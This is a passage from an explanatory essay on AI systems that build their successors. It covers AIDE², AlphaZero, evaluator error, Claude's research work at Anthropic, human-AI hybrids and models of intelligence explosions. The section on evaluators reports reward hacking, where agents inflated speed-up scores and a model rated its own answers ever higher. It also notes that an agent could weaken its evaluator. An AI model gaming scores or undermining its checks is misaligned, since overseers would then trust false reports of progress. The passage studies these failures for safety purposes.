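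In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had spent two years engineering, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks not used for selection. One of them involved the core of a weather-forecasting model, a type of problem that had not come up during the run.

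The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and reread its whole history at every step. The final agent switched among five strategies, from cautious changes to complete rewrites, and read a short summary of its history instead. On two of the benchmarks, the final agent's prompts were about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

This comes close to a single step of Kelly's proposal, because the production agent, which people had built, did the rewriting and designed an agent at least as good as itself. But Kelly's case for intermediate intelligences depends on designs that people could not produce alone, and nothing suggests that Weco's engineers could not have written the new agent themselves with more time.

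The main run also had one fixed designer, which edited each improved agent in turn. None of the improved agents took over the editing. To test whether an improved agent would make a better designer, Srikanth and colleagues put the version from the 47th step in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent. Each did three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent seemed to get near its final grade sooner, but with three runs each, the researchers considered the test inconclusive.

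### Three routes into the next model

A successor in the fuller sense has new weights, whereas a new harness changes how well an existing model works. The three mechanisms in *From AGI to ASI* (better code and designs, better data, and division of labour) can all help produce a new model.

An AI system can contribute most directly to its successor by producing better code and designs. It might speed up the training software, as AlphaEvolve did, or propose a different architecture. These changes are hard to test. A new harness can attempt a set of tasks in hours, but measuring one proposed change to a language model's development takes a full training run, according to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026). The method in that paper uses a second model to predict how much each proposal would help, and checks the predictions with a small number of real runs. This method can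 evaluate many more proposals, but less reliably than full training runs.

The second route goes through data. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest example. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p(a) for each possible move a, along with a forecast v of the result. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore hundreds of continuations, returning most often to the promising ones. The share of visits that each move receives, π(a), is a better guide than the network's first impression because it takes account of what might follow. Once the game has ended with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the training program adjusts the network to reduce

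(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a).

The first term of the loss brings the forecast closer to the actual result. The second works like the pretraining loss, except that the target is the search's preferences instead of the next word. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.2 and the search gave it 0.7, training pushes the network towards 0.7. A small third term penalizes large weights. The new network then guides a better search, which provides a better target for the next round.

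Distillation trains a model to reproduce directly what a slower or larger process produced. A language model can help train its successor in a similar way. It works through a problem at length many times, an evaluator picks out the attempts that reach the right answer, and the next model trains on them. *From AGI to ASI* considers it plausible that models which reason at length already supply better training data for their successors this way. However, few of the important questions in AI research can be judged as reliably as who won a game of chess.

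Dividing work among agents can help even if no individual model improves. A language model is expensive to train but cheap to copy, so a company can have one agent plan a project, fifty run experiments and others look for mistakes. Together they might finish work that no single agent could, including work on the next model. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the money that runs one agent today would run at least 64 in three years. But copies of a model share its blind spots, so a team of them may find fewer errors than its size suggests.

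### Why the evaluator is the weak point

All three routes depend on telling good proposals from bad ones. Suppose that an AI system makes 10,000 proposals, of which 1% are real improvements. The evaluator passes every real improvement and wrongly passes only 1% of the rest. It sounds like an excellent evaluator, but it accepts 100 good changes and 99 worthless ones, because there are so many more bad proposals to make mistakes about. The result depends on how common real improvements are as well as on the error rate:

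| Real improvements among 10,000 proposals | Bad proposals wrongly passed | Good changes accepted | Worthless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | about 100 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 100 | about 10 |

As a design gets better, good changes usually become harder to find. If they fall from 1% of proposals to 0.1%, about ten in eleven accepted changes are worthless, even though the evaluator is as accurate as before. An AI system that produces more proposals of the same quality doesn't reduce that share, since it adds good and bad changes in the same proportion.

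Srikanth and colleagues point out that when AIDE² accepts a worthless rewrite by mistake, that rewrite becomes the base for all later ones, so one lucky score can send the rest of the search in the wrong direction. They also found it hard to tell which parts of the final agent improved its performance. One part, a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, changed none of the agent's choices when the researchers replayed it on their test runs.

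Luck alone can also produce what looks like steady progress. Suppose none of AIDE²'s 99 rewrites had made any difference and the grades differed only by chance. The second grade would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of "improvements" would be 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, however small the random differences were. AIDE² kept seven rewrites in its main run, and two and four in two others. These counts alone are weak evidence that the gains were real, and the outside benchmarks are much better evidence.

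An evaluator can also be wrong in a consistent way, and a search will then find whatever the evaluator overrates. This is called reward hacking: a system raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues tested for it by asking agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checking how much of the speed-up remained when the code ran in a real training program. The original agent hacked the score in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, although selection had not targeted this reduction. The final agent also contained a repair for a faulty scoring script. These results are encouraging, but hacking was still common, and an agent that can repair its evaluator may also be able to weaken it.

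*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes two failures of this kind. In one study, a model rated its own answers more and more highly while their accuracy stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were for. A proper check therefore needs tasks that played no part in choosing the changes, and a grader that doesn't share the first evaluator's errors. Of 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving, only 60% used such tasks, and only 22% checked the results of two or more repeats of the whole loop.

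A design process can produce a better product without itself improving. The direct way to test whether the process has improved is to give an earlier and a later designer the same starting system and budget, then compare what they produce. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement process, but only four had made this comparison. AIDE² was tested this way, with inconclusive results, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's 11-point advantage over a fixed designer comes from a weaker test.

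These problems are mildest when the evaluator is judging a matrix method, which anyone can check exactly. They are much worse when it is judging a new model's ability to do research, which becomes apparent slowly and in many different ways. However, a chain of designers most needs to judge research ability.

### What Claude does at Anthropic

AI companies run the loop on a much larger scale than any of these experiments, but they publish little about it. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (2026). One weakness is that the company is reporting on its own product, but the paper describes its tests and gives several reasons to discount the results.

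In one test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

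The 52-fold speed-up applies to this code and does not mean that Anthropic can train its main models 52 times faster. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic advises readers to use the figures only to compare models with each other and with the researcher. The test also has an unusually good evaluator, since a clock measures speed and a fixed set of checks catches errors. It measures how well Claude searches for faster code once someone else has chosen that goal.

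Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Claude proposed a next step, and another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the human's step or the model's was better. Mythos Preview's suggestions won 64% of these comparisons, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the model's suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

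Suppose the two sets together represent all research decisions, and the researcher goes astray in a fraction q of them. The model's suggestion is then better in 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of cases, which is above one half only if q is greater than about 0.68. Letting the model decide everything would therefore make sense only if researchers went wrong more than about two-thirds of the time. The model could still be valuable as an adviser, but someone would need to know when to follow its suggestions, and nobody in a real session can see in advance how things will turn out.

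In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude also debugs. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days.

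Anthropic gives this as an example of its most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude's success rate on these tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges each session, and counts it as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Because the judge is closely related to the system it evaluates, the exact figure is less reliable than the direction of change.

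### A test that anyone can try

Conitzer wanted evidence that did not come from a company, so as an ordinary user he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could, from scratch, with the computing power available to it. It did so from a single prompt with almost no detail on how to proceed. When he asked it to improve the resulting small model, it tried many kinds of changes, apparently with some success.

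The new model was far less capable than its maker, as expected with so little computing power. Conitzer thinks the main lesson is that an AI system can carry out many of the necessary steps by itself. The test does not show that it can have radically new ideas. He adds that the companies have stronger models, fewer restrictions and vastly more resources. With these advantages, he says, a few important improvements to the algorithms might be enough for a system to train a successor more powerful than itself. This is conjecture, but his test suggests that a lack of computing power limited the system more than any inability to carry out the steps.

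### How much of the process people still control

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap for AI systems that build their own successors. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes its five levels:

| Level | What the AI system does |
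|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Takes over decisions about what to learn next |
| 4 | Also decides how to adapt once it is in use |
| 5 | Redesigns the process of improvement itself |

The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels. They placed 75.4% at Level 1 or 2 and 5.9% (about 29 papers) at Level 5. They regard coding as the clearest way forward because tests give immediate feedback, whereas experiments in robotics or medicine are slow and expensive. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the researchers also hope self-improving systems will hold down the rising cost of developing new models.

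A paper can reach Level 5 with a tiny system that improves very little, because the levels measure who controls the process, not how well it works. The levels can also be hard to apply. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the agent that does the rewriting, which sounds like Level 5, but people chose its tests and the rules of its archive. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a later roadmap with seven milestones, partly addresses this problem by separating what improves from who drives the improvement.

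Even at Level 5, according to The Rundown AI, people could still set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to computing power and veto the release of a new model. Most of today's systems leave people much more to do. In the two experiments with self-rewriting agents, people chose the tasks, the budget and the rule for keeping a change. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found the same division in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, where people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

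The decisions still left to people may be the ones that matter most, and a system that cannot choose a worthwhile problem arguably cannot drive progress on its own. Anthropic says it is unclear whether current training methods can produce this judgement, but argues that most progress consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, people who only choose directions could still oversee far more research than before.

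Choosing directions also takes less time than checking results, and human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's public website.

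## People and machines combined as the designer

As long as people choose the goals and the tests, the designer of the next AI model is partly human. A hybrid intelligence is a person or group of people joined with machines so that the combination does the thinking. Kelly's list of possible minds includes one such hybrid, a "half-machine, half-animal symbiont", and a mind that exists to enhance one person's mind and is useless to anyone else. A hybrid could serve as an intermediate intelligence. Several researchers had planned similar combinations long before Kelly wrote his list.

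### Early plans for amplifying human intelligence

The British psychiatrist Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, explained how people of average intelligence might build a machine to solve problems that were beyond them. He first observed that answers are easy to produce. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes about 73 binary digits to encode. Ashby calculated that if each left or right turn of a colliding molecule counts as a digit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than 100,000 times a second. They produce false equations just as readily. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false ones, so Ashby treated intelligence as the power to select well.

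Ashby argued that a person's small selection can set off a much larger one, just as a stoker who shovels coal can drive a whole factory. This was his answer to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. In his example, a man who knows two plumbers decides to ring the one called Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

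AlphaEvolve's users write an evaluator and leave the search to the machine. Someone who asks only for "a greater mind" hasn't given the machine a specific criterion for testing candidates. The search must also be feasible. Ashby imagined a problem with 1,000 parts and 100 options for each. Testing every combination would take far longer than the age of the universe. If each part can be settled separately, there are only 100,000 options to test, which would take little more than a day at one per second.

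In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) argued that people and computers should work together much more closely. He recorded his own work and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He once spent hours converting the results of six experiments into a common form, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the calculating, searching and plotting. If a computer instantly did the 85% spent on preparation, the work would go about 6.7 times as fast (1/0.15), because the remaining 15% would take as long as before. The 85% comes from one person's record, but the same kind of limit applies to any team in which a person keeps part of the work.

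Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary, because machines would eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking. He thought the partnership might last "10 or 500" years. He called it symbiosis, and distinguished it from "humanly extended machines", in which people do only the jobs that engineers have failed to automate.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) planned a system that would improve itself. It consisted of a trained person together with that person's tools, language and working methods, and he doubted that native intelligence was what limited it. He recommended starting with four to six programmers, who would build tools for their own programming, so that each tool would speed up work on the next. Engelbart called this feedback "regenerative", and it is recursive self-improvement with people in the loop. If no gains were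 obvious after a year or so, he advised bringing in more careful science.

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) thought that amplifying people was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest problems in building a mind had already been solved in human beings. He suggested letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments and building software that would make a group of people act as a "combination organism". He also thought that a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users, which would be an emergent mind of Kelly's fifth type.

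Hybrids could take three main forms: teams of people who use AI software, people with brain implants, and enhanced brains or brains copied into a computer. Only the teams are common, so nearly all the evidence comes from them.

### How long the advantage lasted in chess

Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he played 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and won every game. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, and a year later he played a match in Spain in which both players had a computer's help.

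A 2005 chess tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines to compete. In a passage reprinted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), Kasparov says that the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. Kasparov says their skill at making the computers analyze positions deeply mattered more than the grandmasters' understanding of chess or the other teams' faster machines.

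According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the person on a human-computer chess team usually chose which program to follow when several disagreed, and added little chess judgement. The programs then became so strong that the person's choices no longer helped. Today's strongest programs work on different principles and still disagree, but another program now chooses between them.

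*AI in Chess* (2026) dates the era of human-computer teams from 1998 to about 2014, but this is only a rough guide because the main series of tournaments had ended by about 2008 and the old games are difficult to grade. One source of bias, according to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, is that many teams had used earlier versions of the program that later graded their play.

*AI in Chess* puts the gap between people and the best programs at 820 rating points. Under the standard rating formula, the weaker player's expected share of the points is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) for a gap of d rating points, or less than 1% for a gap of 820. A person who overrules such a program is usually making a mistake. People may stay useful for longer in AI research, because researchers still have to decide what counts as a good result, whereas the rules of chess define winning.

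### When a person improves the result

The broadest evidence on human-AI teams comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse, by about 0.23, than whichever of people or AI was better alone.

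Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read an almost entirely new set of studies. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

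The averages combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when it was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

A simple model shows why this matters. A person who sees an AI's answer can gain or lose only when the two disagree. Suppose the task has two possible answers, and let s be the share of disagreements in which the person picks the right one. Then

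team accuracy = P(both right) + s × P(only one right).

The team does better than its better partner only if the person's s is higher than the value that always following that partner would give. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from a single study. The last two columns of the table are model estimates, which assume that the person's and the AI's errors are independent.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Value of s needed | Value of s achieved |
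|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 61% | 86% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 69% | 60% |

People chose between the two answers much better than they needed to with the birds, but so badly with the hotel reviews that accepting the AI's answer every time would have been more accurate. If the AI improved to 95% on the reviews while people stayed at 55%, they would have to choose correctly in 94% of disagreements to add anything. Giving a person the final say therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the AI improves.

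Dividing the work may avoid this problem, because then nobody has to second-guess a stronger partner. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show whether this helps. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, but this finding is exploratory and other features of those experiments may explain it. Teams in the 2024 analysis also did better at creating things than at choosing among fixed options, though their small gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance.

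Conversation may also help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher with an AI model than alone, and they gained even on questions the model could not solve by itself. In a second set of data, where people only received advice, they gained nothing when the AI was wrong. These gains are relative to people working alone, so teams could still do worse than the better partner would alone.

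A person can also learn a new way of thinking from a model. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) describes a tool whose model, trained on more than 50,000 fonts, reduces the 4,096 pixels of a letter to 40 numbers. Users can make a letter bolder by moving those numbers in one direction. The model learned to keep the space inside an "A" open as the strokes thicken, a rule that professional designers follow. Users can learn to think in terms of such operations themselves. Engineers might come to understand unfamiliar AI designs in a similar way, though fonts are much simpler than minds.

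The 2024 analysis covered only tasks that both a person and an AI could attempt alone. Kelly's proposal concerns designs people cannot produce alone, so the analysis's averages don't test its best case.

### Programmers and research teams

Programming is closer to the work of designing an AI system. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced open-source developers to list their upcoming tasks, then randomly allowed or banned AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

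METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for new recruits was 4% less, and its interval also included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

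When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. The inference depends on the new code being as good as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

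There is less evidence about scientific research. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) sent authors AI-written feedback on about 15,500 preprints in 2024 and compared these with a similar number of papers that received none. The feedback raised the number of revisions within a month by 12.55%, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. It had no clear effect on established authors. The main result concerns how often authors revised, which is weak evidence about whether the science improved.

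*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 73 scholars and 25 language models predicted which features of academic papers go with discussion of racial or gender inequality. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is chance. On the simpler predictions about race, the average scholar scored 0.411 and the average model 0.416. When the researchers pooled the predictions within each group, the scholars scored 0.584 and the models 0.475, because the scholars' ideas were more varied. On combinations of features, individual models did much better than individual scholars, scoring 0.400 against 0.128. The study did not test mixed teams, but it suggests that people can add variety even where the average model predicts as well as the average person.

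A person can also supply knowledge that the AI lacks. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a theorist who used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem over eight rounds of instructions. The model planned the paper and expanded the proofs, while the theorist pointed out relevant earlier work and corrected a step that relied on a false assumption. Teams must also agree on what is good, and *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) suggests that this shared evaluation may become the bottleneck when each member works in a private AI session.

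### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain, and software translates them into text, speech or cursor movements. A fast enough link might let a person and an AI system work together without the delay of typing and reading. Vinge guessed in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second.

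Implants that read speech are still much slower than ordinary speech. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported that a woman with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, had produced 62 words a minute through an implant by trying to speak, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute. English carries roughly one bit per letter, since each letter is fairly predictable from the ones before it, so the implant's rate is about 6 bits per second, compared with about 15 for ordinary speech.

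Neuralink, the best-known brain-computer interface company, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 and had 21 people in its trials two years later. The participants had paralysis and stood to gain a great deal from the implant. A healthy engineer would communicate more slowly with it than by speaking or typing.

Better electrodes will raise the data rate of brain-computer links, but the brain may be the tighter limit. In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human thought and action proceed at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. If they are right, a faster link into the brain would mostly deliver data faster than the person could use it. Vinge also thought a high-capacity link would be hard to build, because it would require detailed knowledge of the brain's structure and an enormous number of precisely placed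 electrodes.

### Enhanced and emulated brains

Another approach is to change the brain through drugs, gene editing or embryo selection. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most about 11.5 IQ points, and selection based on present genetic predictions would add much less. Repeating the selection over several generations could add more, but the last generation would still have to grow up before they could design minds.

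An emulated brain would be a copy of a particular brain running on a computer. Chalmers pointed out that the copy would be no more intelligent than the original, but it could run faster, and people could make many copies. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight after a thousand years of thought. But human researchers make discoveries when they have enough time, so a fast emulated team might design a successor that would have taken the original people centuries.

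Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how each connection changes as the brain learns.

### The case for enhancing people first

Yudkowsky and others argue that people should enhance human intelligence before anyone builds AI more capable than people. Their concern is alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. They say today's researchers don't know how to align a system far more capable than themselves, and might not get a second chance if they failed. They think more intelligent researchers would be more likely to succeed.

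Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares doubt the usual reply that AI systems could do this research themselves. People would need to trust such a system before relying on its advice on making other systems trustworthy. An enhanced person starts with human emotions and social instincts and grows up among other people, so if enhanced people took the first step beyond present human ability, that step would not depend on solving alignment.

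Time is the most obvious difficulty. A child born from an embryo selected in 2026 would be about 25 in 2052. If AI companies produced two generations of models a year, they would have produced about 50 by then. The plan therefore depends on a long halt to advanced AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares also call for. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but nobody has a method that makes a healthy adult much more intelligent.

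Enhancement has its own dangers. Brain surgery can injure people, and an error in gene editing could affect a person for life. Vinge thought that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", because people evolved to treat competition as deadly. He suggested that a mind built from scratch might be more benign. Human values have been compatible with a great deal of cruelty, and nobody knows whether they would survive a very large increase in intelligence. The case for enhancement is most secure when the increase is small, because exceptionally intelligent people already exist and their motives are familiar. But a small increase also helps least with alignment.

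The person in a hybrid may also have little influence on the design. Suppose the AI part proposes 1,000 design decisions a day and the person needs five minutes to examine each one. She can examine 96 in an eight-hour day. If she approves the rest unread, her values have no influence on about nine decisions in ten, and the hybrid is close to being what Licklider called a humanly extended machine. If she reads them all, her team will be about ten times slower than a competitor with no human reviewer.

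## Whether each generation speeds up the next

A company that lets its AI systems work without a human reviewer gains most if each system also speeds up the work on the next. Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in design ability. The thesis leaves out time. Forty-nine successive gains of 10% multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold whether they take 49 months or 49 years. The pace depends on how much each system adds to later research and on how long a generation takes.

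### The standard growth model

Many models of recursive self-improvement use an equation that economists developed to describe the growth of technology:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, A rises by more each year, but every doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is greater than 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, so the curve of A against time approaches a vertical asymptote.

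Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the previous one. If the first takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 13.8 months | 12 months | 9.7 months |
| 5th | 20.9 months | 12 months | 5.2 months |
| 10th | 41.8 months | 12 months | 1.8 months |
| First ten together | 242 months | 120 months | 56 months |

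With r at 1.3, A would become infinite after about 64 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The equation might describe growth well over a huge range of capability and then fail when growth reaches some limit.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Where does r come from? Ord explains that several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

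dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is positive, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

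With a fixed human staff, r is simply 1 − β, which is below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. AI could change this. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems that do research as well as a person. When they need half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then L = CA, where C is the computing power available, and substituting this for L gives

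dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

If C stays constant, so does δC^λ, and the equation has the standard form with

r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is therefore faster than exponential when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 1.52 and harder ideas divide it by 1.23, so it rises by 23% and r is 1.3. If λ is still 0.6 but β is 0.8, easy ideas run out sooner. Harder ideas then divide the growth rate by 1.74, which more than cancels the effect of the extra researchers, so the rate falls by 13% with each doubling and r is 0.8.

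The model increases the number of researchers but keeps their quality fixed, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that an intelligence explosion still needs a separate model. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research on making their successors more intelligent. That holds only if nothing else limits the research, and the equation has no term for the computing power that experiments use.

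### Why generation time matters

Developers have to test an idea, train a model that uses it and check that model before it can help with the next idea. The standard equation leaves out this delay because it is continuous, so each discovery speeds up research immediately. Ord compares the process to the howl of feedback between a microphone and its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are usually too short to notice, while the steps in AI development may last for months.

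Growth in steps gives a very different result from continuous growth. Take r = 2 and k = 1, with A starting at 1 and time measured in years. Under the continuous equation, A reaches infinity at the end of the first year. If the gains arrive only once a year, A becomes A + A² at each step. It is 2 at the end of the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite in every year. A also stays finite under any other growth rule with a fixed generation time, because only a finite number of steps happen before a given date and each step adds a finite amount.

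An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to approach zero. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months,

and infinitely many generations fit into two years. Ord proves that in this stepwise model an asymptote appears only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. The gains don't have to grow, so adding one unit of capability per generation would be enough. The times do have to shrink quickly. Generations of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, where each is 12 months divided by its place in the series, get closer and closer to zero but have no finite total.

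If no generation can take less than a month, the first four still take 22.5 months, but every later one takes a full month. After three years there have been 17 generations. If each doubles capability, A has risen 131,072-fold and continues to grow 4,096-fold a year. From then on growth is exponential, or faster if later generations multiply capability by more than earlier ones did.

Ord concludes that when development happens in steps, growth is by default faster than exponential but has no asymptote. In the continuous equations, such growth is a rare special case. His theorem describes the shape of the curve but does not limit how high it can rise in a few years, and the missing asymptote would make little difference to a company that built 17 successors in three years.

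In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined generations getting shorter as AI researchers took over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast and need only one year for the second and half a year for the third, so the whole infinite series takes four years. But a new generation of chips also needs factories, and faster thinking does not speed up their construction to the same degree. Changing the code around a model is much quicker because it needs no new chips or training run. The AIDE² system tried 99 rewrites of a research agent in eight days.

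### Arguments that the process will stall

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that recursive self-improvement will slow down well before AI systems are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He warns against extending a steep curve into the future. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026. The actual population is a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion.

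Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's use of Turing as evidence that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before others had made the easy discoveries, so his success cannot show that returns will stay as high later. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing intelligent systems, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always make someone better at designing them.

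Much of Thorstad's case rests on ideas getting harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 because companies put far more people and money into chip research as its productivity fell 18-fold. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same decline, since the easiest discoveries in any subject run out no matter who makes them.

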